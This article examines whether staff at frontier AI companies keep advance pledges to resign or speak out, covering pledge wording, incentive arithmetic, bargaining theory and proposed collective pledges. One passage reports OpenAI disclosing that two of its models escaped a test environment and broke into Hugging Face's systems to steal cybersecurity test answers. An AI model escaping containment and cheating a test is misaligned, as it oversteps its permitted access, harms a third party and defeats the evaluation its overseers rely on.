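# Do AI employees keep pledges to quit or speak out if their company crosses a line?

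## What a personal tripwire is and how to tell whether it was kept

A personal tripwire is an employee's advance commitment to resign, refuse a piece of work, or speak out if a particular condition is met. Tripwires have drawn attention at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, because many people who work there think that the technology could do catastrophic harm and that competition pushes their own employers to be careless. Someone who takes a job while believing this has an obvious reason to decide beforehand what would be too much. Whether they keep to that decision once in the job depends a good deal on how they worded the promise.

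### The parts of a pledge

An engineer might promise, "If my company lets an army use our models in weapons that choose their own targets, I will resign." The trigger, meaning the event or finding that should set off the promised action, is the company's permission. It can be hard to tell whether the company has given it. A contract might allow every lawful use and never mention weapons. Or it might say that the models should not choose targets unsupervised, but give the company no power to prevent it. If the contract is secret, the engineer may never read it. So the pledge also needs a judge, who decides whether the trigger has occurred. The judge is the engineer unless the engineer names someone else.

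The promised action is vague, since a person can resign publicly, or quietly for a better-paid job at a rival. It also has no deadline, so an engineer who has not left a year after the contract could still be planning to.

Deadlines matter more than usual here because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or share options that vest, meaning that the employee owns them only after staying for a set time. Anyone who leaves sooner loses the unvested part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over the safety of AI, left after four months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that his equity there would have begun to vest at six. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A pledge to resign would have needed a deadline, such as giving notice within thirty days, to prevent him from waiting two more months to collect his Anthropic equity.

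Tripwires also differ in their audience. A private note can remind an employee what they once thought, but nobody else can use it. A statement to a manager gives the employer a chance to change course, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the employee followed through. Strangers can compare a public promise with what the employee later does. A collective pledge is a promise to act together, and it may bind nobody until a set number of people have signed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes using a conditional pledge to coordinate a work stoppage.

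### Hard lines and soft lines

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee who keeps a written list of conditions for quitting, sorts them into "hard" and "soft" lines. A hard line is an event that other people could check, such as the company abolishing its safety board. A soft line depends on the employee's own judgement, such as losing trust in the leadership. The condition "if the company breaks its safety policy" is hard, or nearly so, but adding the single word "seriously" before "breaks" makes it soft.

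The philosopher Joe Carlsmith publicly set a soft tripwire when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He had agreed with the company that he would get its approval for writing about his work there and could otherwise write freely, so long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he found that he still could not do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, he would take that as "a strong reason to leave". It would be very hard to catch him breaking this commitment, because only he can say whether the trigger has occurred, and other reasons may outweigh a strong reason to leave. The statement is still useful because it put on record what he cared about before he had colleagues and a salary there to weigh against it. He also said he would try to keep his finances such that he could comfortably leave.

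Hard lines also have a weakness, because an employer can get around them. The engineer's company, for example, can sell to a contractor that sells to the army. A soft line avoids this problem because it covers whatever the employee comes to find intolerable, including things nobody foresaw. But by the time the employee applies it, they will have spent years inside the company, which may have changed what they find intolerable.

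A tripwire can hold an employee to an earlier judgement, and it can also deter the employer. An employee who suspects that pay, friendships and habit will later make almost anything look acceptable can decide now what would be unacceptable. A private note could serve this first purpose if it were precise enough that the employee would be embarrassed to ignore it. It can't deter the employer, because the company has to know about the promise, believe it, and mind losing the person. The company also has to be able to tell which act would trigger the promise, so vague lines deter poorly.

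A tripwire meant to hold an employee to a judgement succeeds if the employee resigns when the trigger occurs, but one meant to deter the company succeeds if the trigger never occurs. A resignation therefore shows that the deterrent failed, and it also uses up most or all of the employee's leverage.

### Things that resemble a tripwire

A company's if-then safety policy has the same form as a personal tripwire, but it binds the company rather than its employees. OpenAI's policy defines a "critical" level of risk, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to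 a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the critical level, but by the end of the month OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Either way, the policy did not require any employee to act. An employee could pledge to quit if OpenAI reached the critical level and did not pause, but would then depend on the company to report that it had reached that level.

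Open letters are easier to mistake for pledges, because people sign them. Employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier" in the same month, and it drew 1,224 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the full text, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but promise nothing about their own conduct. Another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", concerned the Pentagon's demand to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed it, by Fortune's count (2026). In the passage quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, the signers call on their leaders to keep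 refusing, but don't commit to doing anything if the leaders agree. A signer who stayed on after a deal may have been inconsistent, but broke no promise made in that passage.

Finally, some people resign without any known earlier pledge to do so. In March 2026, a robotics manager at OpenAI said she had resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon (AFP, *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal*, 2026). Coxon's departure seems to have been similar, because Axios describes a breaking point and not a line he had drawn beforehand. Both cases are evidence that people at AI companies sometimes give up their jobs on principle, but they don't help show whether people keep their pledges, because neither person is known to have made one.

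### Where the advice comes from

The best-known career guidance on the subject is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), published by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It tells readers who take such a job "to actually be willing to leave" if they come to think the work harmful, but it stops short of recommending tripwires. Under the heading "Be ready to quit", it advises them to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make switching jobs very hard, to keep asking themselves whether they still could, and to keep money and intellectual influences outside the company. It also suggests having friends outside the company, so that not everyone they talk to depends on its success for an income. Its stated reason is that "golden handcuffs" (high pay structured to reward staying) lead some people to leave later than they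 think they should, though it does not say how many.

All of this advice concerns the ability to leave. 80,000 Hours never names an event that should make a reader resign, or asks readers to write one down or announce it. Someone could follow all the advice and still have no tripwire. Someone could also have a clear tripwire but be unable to afford to quit, perhaps because of a large mortgage. That is probably worse, because they have made a promise without the means to keep it.

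The idea of publishing lines came up in April 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told everyone at a frontier AI company to quit at once, arguing that the company would change them rather than the other way round. On that view, a tripwire comes too late. A commenter posting as Jason took no position on whether Elmore was right, but thought two of the implied claims were worth considering: that people underestimate how far money, power and prestige will bend their judgement, and that they overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them.

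Jason then asked how far people who join anyway could protect themselves. The possibilities listed were a plan for checking, as objectively as possible, whether the company was influencing them; living well below their salary and saving most of the rest; a social life independent of the company; and a public commitment to "yellow lines" and "red lines". Crossing a yellow line would make the employee seriously consider reversing course, and crossing a red one would oblige them to do it. Jason raised these ideas as a question and allowed that no such technique might work. Nobody in the thread took up the question. By 2026, a blogger who writes as lovkush had gone further, arguing that staff worried about catastrophe are obliged to share their red lines publicly.

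Yellow and red describe how much the employee promises to do, while hard and soft describe how anyone could tell that it is time to act, so a line of either colour can be hard or soft. For example, "I will resign if I lose trust in the leadership" is red and soft. Carlsmith's line about his writing is yellow and soft, which makes it about as undemanding as a public line can be.

### Five outcomes

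Suppose the engineer's company signs the weapons contract, and nobody disputes its terms. If the engineer resigns over it within a reasonable time, the pledge was *kept*. If the engineer stays, it was *broken*, even if the engineer had good reasons for staying and explains them candidly. Calling a pledge broken does not imply that the person did wrong.

The terms of a pledge are often disputed, in which case the outcome is *trigger disputed*. In 2018 several senior people at Google signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026 Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. Alexander Turner, a researcher who quit over the contract, believed it gave away the company's ability to restrict how the military used its AI. He argued in Transformer that the contract appeared to violate the pledge, and that a signer could honestly do one of three things: explain how staying was consistent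 with the pledge, explain why they no longer held it, or quit. A signer who does the first is disputing the trigger. A signer who renounces the pledge only after the trigger has occurred has broken it, though openly.

The label *employer gave way* covers cases where the threat worked. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, employees threatened to leave. He then resumed control (80,000 Hours), so they never had to go. The label does not imply that the cause was good or that the threat alone changed the outcome. At Google in 2018, hundreds of staff signed a letter against a Pentagon contract and several resigned before management reversed course (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), so it is hard to say how much fear of further departures contributed to the reversal.

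A tripwire counts as *never tested* if its trigger has not occurred or the employee leaves before it does. Carlsmith's remains untested as long as he can write as he wishes.

### Why there is no percentage

Nobody can calculate what share of the pledges that came due at AI companies were kept, and such a figure would mislead even if someone produced one.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the apparent rate of kept pledges can be from the true one. A hundred employees of one company resolve to resign if it drops a certain safety promise. Ten say so in public and ninety tell nobody. Fifteen of the hundred, including one public pledger, become uneasy and leave before anything happens. The company then drops the promise, and 12 of the remaining 85 resign. Three of the 12 had pledged in public and nine had not, but three of those nine tell a newspaper that they had always planned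 to resign over this. The true rate is 12 in 85, or 14%. A reader of the newspaper knows of six people who kept their pledge and six public pledgers who stayed, and would put the rate at 50%. Someone who thinks the early leavers honoured the spirit of their pledge would count 27 in 100. If the threat of resignations had made the company keep its promise, the pledges would have succeeded, but there would be no rate to compute.

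Each of these distortions appears in the real cases. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. If he had promised to leave once the company cut corners, his pledge would have counted as never tested, even though he gave up his Anthropic equity over that worry. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days. People who resign quietly, or who cross out a private note and go back to work, get no such attention.

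Personal tripwires are harder to count than signatures on an open letter. Within a day of the publication of "Pacing the Frontier", Andrew Trask used only the names on its website and staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed it, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, in figures that thezvi reproduces. There is no list of employees who have promised themselves that they would leave. One would be hard to compile afterwards, because someone who has just resigned has a strong motive to remember having had a line, and someone who stayed has a strong motive to remember it as further off than it was.

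An outsider can examine individual cases. They need a dated record of what the person promised, some evidence about the trigger that does not come only from the person or the employer, and a record of what the person then did, when, and how.

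## Why incentives can defeat a pledge, and when breaking one is defensible

Suppose the company in the engineer's pledge has signed the weapons contract, and the engineer accepts that the pledge's condition has been met. The promise was free to make, but the engineer now has to decide whether to keep it, knowing that doing so could cost more than a year's income.

### The employee's choice

By resigning, the engineer gives up unvested equity (E), some pay before finding an equally good job (W), the company of colleagues (S), and whatever influence over the employer they believe they have (I). By staying, they have to live with working for a company that has done this, which is a cost to conscience (C). An engineer who made a pledge also risks their reputation. There is some chance (p) that other people will conclude that they broke a promise, and some damage (D) if people do. If the engineer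 prices each item at the sum they would pay to avoid it, they will tend to leave when

E + W + S + I < C + (p × D)

This is a prediction about what the engineer will do, not what they ought to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving would mean losing $900,000 in unvested equity and $150,000 in pay, and that the engineer values staying with colleagues at $100,000 and keeping their influence at $250,000. Leaving then costs $1.4 million in total. The engineer values a clear conscience at $800,000 and would pay $1 million to avoid being known for breaking a promise.

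| Invented case | Cost of leaving | Cost of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $1.4m | $0.8m | Stays |
| Public pledge, soft line (p = 0.3) | $1.4m | $1.1m | Stays |
| Public pledge, hard line (p = 0.9) | $1.4m | $1.7m | Leaves |
| The same hard line, after the unvested equity doubles in value | $2.3m | $1.7m | Stays |

A pledge works mostly through the last term, p × D. A private note barely changes that term, a soft line changes it a little, and a hard line changes it a lot. The pledge doesn't change the equity, and the engineer in the bottom row is as sincere as the one above. Living well below one's salary helps because the same sum of money then matters less.

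Breaking a pledge can also reduce the influence that an employee stayed to keep. Turner's resignation essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), argues that people who break a pledge by staying show everyone they negotiate with that safety-minded staff will not act, so their next commitment counts for less. If so, an engineer who breaks a pledge to keep $250,000 worth of influence will end up with less than that.

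Equity can weaken a pledge even when nobody has to resign, because an employee who owns shares would lose money if a threat to resign succeeded and the company gave up something lucrative. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* discusses what a company's staff would do if it stopped developing more capable models. One commenter recommended paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value during such a pause, because a share of future profits would lose most of its value. A commenter on *Why I Left Google DeepMind* complained that Google pays DeepMind staff in the parent company's stock, which gives them a reason to care about its share price over the lab's stated mission.

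### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Someone may voluntarily take on a loss like p × D because limiting their own freedom can help them in a negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling gives an example in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he merely announces that he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so a seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

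A bet like this is a commitment contract, an agreement that makes a person lose something of value if they break a promise. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. A public pledge is harder to cancel this way because its enforcers are all the people who might think less of the person for breaking it. Schelling was clear that this audience must be able to see both the promise and the outcome. A smaller audience can also work. One reader of Turner's essay recalled offering, when Turner joined DeepMind, to commit in advance to considering him "a massive jerk" if he did anything selfish for the sake of his Google stock.

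Schelling supported his argument with examples from wage talks, tariffs and military threats, not with experiments, though he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw the idea constantly at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The argument applies only partly to resignations. The engineer threatened to leave in order to stop the contract. Once the company has signed, leaving will not stop it, and both sides would be better off if everyone forgot the threat. On Schelling's account, the usual reason to carry out a failed threat is to make later threats believable, as when a union goes through with a costly strike. But an engineer who resigns cannot threaten that employer again. Most of the credibility gained goes to colleagues who have made their own pledges, while the engineer bears the whole loss.

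This makes a threat to resign less believable than a threat to refuse a piece of work or object in front of colleagues, which an employee can stay and do again.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, deals with the same problem from the organisation's side. It distinguishes exit, which is leaving an organisation in decline, from voice, which is trying to change it by complaining or arguing. The possibility of exit gives voice much of its force, because managers have a reason to listen to people they might lose. Someone who leaves can no longer threaten to, and loses their voice inside the organisation. Loyalty delays exit, which can give voice time to work, but it can also trap people. Hirschman described members who stay to prevent the worst and find it harder to leave as things deteriorate, because there is more to prevent.

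*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article looking back at Hirschman's book after fifty years, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. The article applies this to public services, but an AI researcher with a year of shares still to vest seems to be in the same middle position, able to leave but visibly reluctant to. Easy exit has a drawback too, since somebody with a good offer from a rival may find it easier to go quietly than to argue.

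### The employer's choice

The company has its own sum to do. Let G be what it gains by crossing the line. If n people have signed a pledge, each has a chance q of leaving, and each costs k to replace, the threat should deter the company when

n × q × k > G

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the contract is worth $200 million. Six hundred employees have signed the pledge, but each has only a 3% chance of leaving, so the company expects to lose 18 people. If each departure costs $1 million, the expected loss is $18 million, so the company accepts the contract. Now suppose the signers are three leading researchers. Each has a 50% chance of leaving and would cost $200 million to lose, counting delays to the main product and the people who would follow them out. The expected loss is $300 million, so the company should refuse the contract.

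Turner reasoned similarly at Google. He judged that the company could withstand a hundred research engineers quitting, and concentrated on the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, whose departure he thought could wreck its main AI project. There is some evidence that losing a few such people hurts. Dean and several other senior researchers announced their exits on 5 August 2026, moments after Google said that Demis Hassabis would give up the title of chief executive of DeepMind and become chairman. Fortune's *The End of an Era at Google DeepMind* (2026) described the upheaval as part of one of the most damaging runs of departures in the lab's history. The article did not quantify the damage, however, and delayed models and an internal fight over defence contracts were also hurting morale. There is also no public sign that Dean left because of the Pentagon contract, as Turner acknowledges.

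The formula is crude because it counts the harm from each departure separately, although losing five people from one team in a week is surely worse than losing them over two years. It also omits how a long list of signatures affects customers, recruits and the press, which may be the list's main effect.

Instead of giving way, a company can lower q, each person's chance of leaving. Turner worried about this when he considered a coalition of several senior people. Management could offer the most senior of them retention bonuses of $15 million, and if a few accepted, the others would doubt one another and stay too. In the invented case, bonuses for all three researchers would cost $45 million. If the bonuses cut each person's chance of leaving to 10%, the expected loss from departures would fall to $60 million. The total would be $105 million, so the company would still gain from signing a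 $200 million contract.

Employees who are hard to replace can also put pressure on a company not to pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the staff most upset by a pause would be those building the most capable models, who tend to have high status and could take valuable knowledge to a rival. A company that expected them to leave would have a strong reason never to pause. The post proposes warning these employees early, giving them other projects, or offering them long paid leave. A cautious employee's threat may therefore have to outweigh a more ambitious colleague's threat, which may be unspoken.

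Employees may also become easier to replace. One commenter on the post argued that AI talent is scarce mainly because so few people have had access to large computing clusters. The commenter expected more people to learn the work, and companies to increasingly use AI systems and computing power in place of researchers. If so, a pledge could lose its deterrent effect over a few years even if the signers stayed just as determined.

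### Three places where a pledge can fail

The chance that a signer leaves, q, depends on several things going right. The employee has to notice the event, judge that it meets the trigger, and then act. Suppose the chance of noticing is 80%, the chance that someone who notices will judge the trigger met is 50%, and the chance that someone who has judged it met will resign is 60%. Then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

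A person with a 60% chance of resigning once convinced has only a 24% chance of resigning overall. Raising that 60% to 90%, perhaps by saving money, brings the total to 36%. Raising the chance of being convinced from 50% to 90%, by wording the trigger more precisely, brings it to 43%. With these numbers, more precise wording helps more than saving money, though other numbers could reverse that.

Employees may not even know when their company has crossed a line. Late one night, Turner learned from a Signal group chat that Google had signed with the Pentagon, and he writes that the company never announced the deal internally. Someone with fewer contacts might have found out much later, or heard only a reassuring summary.

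Pledges probably fail most often at the second step, when the employee judges whether the event triggers the pledge. Through motivated reasoning, people reach the conclusion they want while feeling that the evidence led them there. An engineer who doesn't want to lose $900,000 and a group of friends can conclude that the contract, on a fair reading, falls just short of the trigger, without ever deciding to break a promise.

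The employer wants the engineer to reach the same conclusion. Schelling saw that when a threat depends on a vaguely defined limit, both sides will want to find that nobody has reached it, and the party under threat can foresee this. He also described how one side can help the other retreat by reinterpreting the original commitment so that the other can concede without seeming to, which he called casuistry. A company might tell staff in a memo that its weapons do not really choose their own targets, because an officer approves each list. The memo might be correct, but its readers are badly placed to tell because they have so much at stake.

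Gradual change makes this easier. Suppose the company first sells the army office software, then tools for planning supply routes, then analysis of drone footage, then suggested targets for an officer to approve one at a time, and later whole lists to approve at once. In the table, staying after a clear breach of the hard line cost the engineer $1.7 million. Spread evenly over ten steps, that is $170,000 a step. An engineer who compares only the newest step with the $1.4 million cost of leaving will never leave, while one who adds up the steps will leave at the ninth. But many people will not keep a running total, and by the ninth step the eighth has become normal.

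Schelling also anticipated that a party under threat can proceed in small steps and so avoid the dramatic act that would trigger the response. He suggested dividing the threat as well, so that a man who might kick a dog faces a modest punishment for each step he takes toward the dog. The engineer could promise to object in writing if the company deletes its ban on weapons work, to refuse related tasks if it bids for a contract, and to resign if it signs one. The early promises are easy enough to keep that others can believe them, and keeping them makes the last one more credible.

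### "Someone worse would replace me"

Employees who stay after their pledge is triggered often say that their replacement would be worse. This is a serious argument, because the effect of leaving depends on how differently the next person would do the job. If the company can hire an equally able engineer who has no objection to the contract, the work goes ahead and the company has one fewer internal critic. If everyone with scruples leaves, people without them will make the company's later decisions.

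A fair calculation of whether to stay has to include the effects of the engineer's work as well as their objections. Suppose the engineer could prevent 5 in every 100 harmful uses of the system and a replacement could prevent 1, so that staying prevents 4 more. If the engineer is also better at the job than the replacement, staying makes the system more capable in the 95 harmful uses that still happen. Resigning might also delay the project by months while the company finds a replacement. The argument for staying is strongest for someone whose job is to restrain the system, such as a safety reviewer with a real veto, and weakest for a gifted engineer who builds it.

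People also tend to claim both that they have great influence and that the company could replace them tomorrow. Both can be true if the influence comes from the position, because anyone who holds it can block a decision. But if the influence comes from the person's own talent and reputation, they are hard to replace and their departure would hurt the company.

Turner responded by asking what the people who stayed had achieved. He called the Pentagon contract perhaps the clearest red line that Google's AI project would ever face, and said that senior staff with ethical concerns had not won a single binding provision. This is a good test, but it can't settle the matter, because Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, and outsiders rarely see the proposals that insiders quietly blocked. Still, an employee who stays to influence the company should be able to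 say, at least to themselves, what they expect to change and by when, because otherwise they could give the same reason for staying no matter what the company did.

One commenter on Turner's essay suggested a more subversive reason to stay, which was to agree to the contract and then comply badly. The commenter cited wartime Bulgaria, which they said promised to cooperate with Nazi Germany and then let administrative obstacles get in the way. Turner agreed that deliberate incompetence is often a smart strategy but doubted it would work at Google, because the contract gave the company no veto and he could think of no senior manager who would try it. Such a policy also has to stay secret, so outsiders cannot tell someone pursuing it from someone who has given in.

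### The case for breaking a pledge

Breaking a pledge is sometimes the right decision rather than a failure of nerve or honesty. Hassabis has given perhaps the best-known argument for distrusting lines drawn in advance. In Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Turner quotes, he recalls trying to negotiate a structure that would guarantee safety at DeepMind without anyone having to trust Google. He came to think it was unrealistic to set bright-line principles years ahead, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He thought even a governance board would probably fail when it mattered. He decided it was better to earn trust inside the company and take part in the discussion when a safety question arose.

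This argument has considerable merit, because someone writing a pledge in 2018 could not know what AI systems would be able to do in 2026 or which wars would be under way. Hassabis told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. An employee who comes to believe that refusing to arm democracies would help dictatorships has changed their mind about something important, and they may be right.

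A pledge can also be worded too broadly, and it would be strange to give up a career because of a badly drafted sentence. Read literally, the engineer's promise covers a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than any human could react, which the engineer may never have meant to oppose. Turner himself made an exception for defences against munitions when he drafted contract terms for Google to propose.

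Keeping a pledge can also hurt other people. If the engineer is the only person who understands a dangerous fault in the system, leaving within thirty days may be reckless. And if the pledge was meant only as a deterrent, the engineer might reasonably ask why anyone should suffer a large loss to carry out a threat that no longer has a purpose.

How bad it is to break a pledge depends partly on who relied on it. Someone who made a private resolution can revise it without wronging anyone, but breaking a collective pledge can wrong the other signers, because some of them may have resigned in the belief that the rest would follow.

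Turner replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they "can't talk [themselves] out of it later". He wrote this about another of Hassabis's statements, that DeepMind's principles had always required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner does not consider this a principle, because nobody can violate a rule that amounts to deciding when the time comes. He answers the claim that a board would fail in a crisis by arguing that an executive at the table faces the same crisis with less transparency and worse incentives, including equity, friendships and a self-image tied to the company. He also notes that Hassabis concluded that trust was better only after he had tried to get a structure that required less trust and Google had refused.

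That last point offers only weak support, since people do learn from failed negotiations. The point about incentives is much stronger. When the trigger arrives, an employee knows more than when they wrote the pledge, but is also more compromised. Hassabis emphasises the added knowledge, while Turner emphasises the compromise.

They may disagree less than it seems about whether anyone may ever abandon a pledge, since Turner thinks it is honest to renounce one openly. He objects to people keeping the credit for having signed while staying silent.

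### Telling an honest change of mind from an excuse

In the inequality, an honest change of mind lowers C, the cost to conscience, because the engineer has learned something about the contract or its effects. In a rationalisation, C falls because E has grown, though the engineer has learned nothing relevant. The two can look identical to observers, and often to the engineer too, so the evidence has to come from how the engineer went about changing their mind.

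The timing of a withdrawal helps show whether an engineer's change of mind is sincere. An engineer who withdraws the pledge a year before any contract is in sight loses some credibility for no immediate reward. One who withdraws it the week the company signs a military contract, citing the complexities of modern warfare, deserves more suspicion, though new facts do sometimes emerge that week.

The reason for breaking a pledge should also be one that the employee didn't already have when they made it. "A hostile state has begun using these weapons against cities" might qualify. "Our competitors will take the contract if we don't" almost never does, because anyone writing a pledge at an AI company already knew about the competitors. People make pledges largely to resist pressures they can foresee, so facing one of those pressures is a poor reason to break the pledge.

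It helps to ask well-informed outsiders who shared the engineer's original worry and have no shares or friends in the company. If a few of them find the new reason for staying persuasive, the engineer's equity is less likely to explain the change of mind. The engineer's record also matters. Someone who has sometimes adopted stricter lines because of new evidence is more believable than someone whose changes have always favoured staying.

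An engineer who honestly revises a pledge can also say where the new line is. Others can hold the engineer to "I now accept missile defence, but I will leave if the system selects people", but not to "I will weigh the benefits and harms of each case", which sets no line. The most convincing step would be to give away the equity that vests because the engineer stayed, since that would remove the most obvious reason to doubt them. Few people would do this, and many sincere people could not afford to, so keeping the equity is weak evidence of insincerity.

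## Proposed pledges: published conditions, regular reviews and collective agreements

An engineer who quietly revises a pledge just as its conditions are about to be met will convince few people. Several proposals from 2026 would make such revisions harder. Some would have individual employees publish a position and keep it up to date, and others would commit hundreds of employees to the same promise.

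### Published lines and six-monthly statements

At a house party, the blogger lovkush raised the idea of published red lines with a researcher who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable. The researcher predicted that it would become a box-ticking exercise, with people copying and pasting a standard statement that had no consequences. Lovkush says their memory of the evening is extremely shaky, so the reply is more useful as an objection than as evidence of opinion inside Anthropic.

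This is a strong objection to soft lines. If a thousand employees posted "I would leave if the company became reckless", none of them would have risked anything, and readers would struggle to pick out the few who meant it. Hard lines are less vulnerable to the objection. A thousand copies of "I will give notice within thirty days if the company abolishes its safety board" ought to worry a company that wants to abolish the board, even if the wording is identical.

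In reply, lovkush suggested dropping the conditions. Every six months, employees would post that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of working at the lab and decided to stay or leave. People could copy this too, but lovkush thought most would not post it without reflecting first. That seems optimistic, since people often confirm that they have read terms and conditions when they have not.

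A statement like this has no trigger, so it isn't a tripwire and nobody can break it. It would mainly help against gradual change. In the earlier example, a company moves toward weapons work in ten steps, each of which troubles the engineer's conscience as much as losing $170,000 would, while leaving costs $1.4 million. If the company takes one step a month, the total at a six-month review is $1.02 million, and the engineer stays. At the next review, six months later, the total is $1.7 million, and the engineer leaves, three months after it first exceeded the cost of leaving. But this works only if the engineer counts from the beginning each time. An engineer who counts only the steps since the last review will count six, then four, and stay both times.

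The idea then shrank to private conversations every six months, in which lovkush or someone else would help the researcher explore their own views. The researcher at first feared the conversations would be an inquisition, then seemed to accept that they would be useful. The two parted without exchanging contact details, and lovkush doubts the conversations will happen.

### A pledge that binds only when enough others sign

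A researcher who stops work alone loses pay and hardly slows the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on 10 May 2026, tries to solve this with a threshold. Each signer would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed too. Economists call such a promise an assurance contract. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if the project reaches its target.

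The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Suppose N is 100, K is three months, and the labs have 240, 180, 150, 120, 105, 100 and 99 signers. None of the 994 signers would have to do anything until one more person signed at the lab with 99, at which point all 995 would have to stop.

A website would collect the signatures. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then it would publish only a tally for each lab, under labels such as "Org. A". The public could see from the tallies how many researchers were willing to act, and signers could tell when to start making plans.

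This design avoids some weaknesses of individual pledges. The trigger is a number, so signers don't have to judge whether the company has behaved badly enough, which is the step where motivated reasoning does the most harm. The names also become public when signers are most tempted to back out, so backing out would put their reputations at risk.

The identity check is harder, because the obvious way to prove that someone works at a lab is to send a message to their work address, and the employer may be able to see it. According to the proposal, there is probably no way to do this without risk, and signers probably also need a way to revoke their pledges, particularly if they change jobs. In the example, a single revocation in either of the two smallest groups would call off the halt. A nervous signer could watch the tally reach 98 and then secretly withdraw, so the site would need a deadline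 for revoking.

The promised action is also vague. Walking away could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but refusing everything except safety projects. A signer could therefore comply by taking a long holiday they had already booked.

The proposal presents a signature as stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, because the signer accepts a personal cost. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the signer thinks a halt is. Suppose a halt would cost each signer $300,000 in lost pay and risk of dismissal, and each of the seven labs has an even chance of reaching its threshold. If those chances are independent, the pledge has a 1 in 128 chance of taking effect, and the expected cost of signing is about $2,300. With three labs, the chance is 1 in 8 and the expected cost is $37,500. Real chances would not be independent,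 since a surge of signatures at one lab would encourage people elsewhere, but a signature would still be weaker evidence of concern when the pledge has to include more labs.

Labs left out of a collective halt could catch up with the leaders. One commenter estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long halt would need people at xAI to take part. On that estimate, even a three-month halt at only the leading labs would use up most or perhaps all of their lead. The same commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but that the period in which a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. *ai safety has 12 months left* estimates that safety researchers will remain scarce for perhaps 12 to 18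 months.

The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who would. Neither the website nor the survey of lab employees that would come first is known to have launched since then, so nobody has tried to reach any value of N.

### An agreement to resign together

A related proposal from 2026 borrows from trade unions. Employees who fear that their company will abandon its safety commitments would sign the same agreement to resign if it crossed certain lines, and the employer would know about the agreement in advance. Common wording matters because an employer whose staff have hundreds of slightly different private lines cannot tell which decision would lead the most people to resign.

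A third party would hold the signatures in escrow, keeping the names secret but telling the employer how many people had signed. This could be done with encryption, on the model of Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that keeps reports sealed until enough people have named the same person. Secrecy protects signers from retaliation, but it weakens the threat. An employer that knows only that 40 people have signed can't tell whether it would lose 40 replaceable engineers or the people who run its main project.

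The hardest part of a pledge is its wording. If the trigger is too minor, nobody will believe that employees would give up millions of dollars over it, but if it is too serious, the danger may already be out of control by the time anyone resigns. The issues that attract signatures may also not be the ones where a pledge is most needed. The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" drew signatures over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but *ai safety has 12 months left* predicts that no one will organise a petition across companies over how to test models for deception.

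A company that wanted to go ahead anyway would study the agreement and do just enough to avoid triggering it. Suppose the signers promise to resign if the company releases a model without an outside safety review. The company could hire a friendly reviewer, allow only two days for the review, or sell access to selected customers and call it a trial. In each case, the signers would end up arguing about what their agreement meant.

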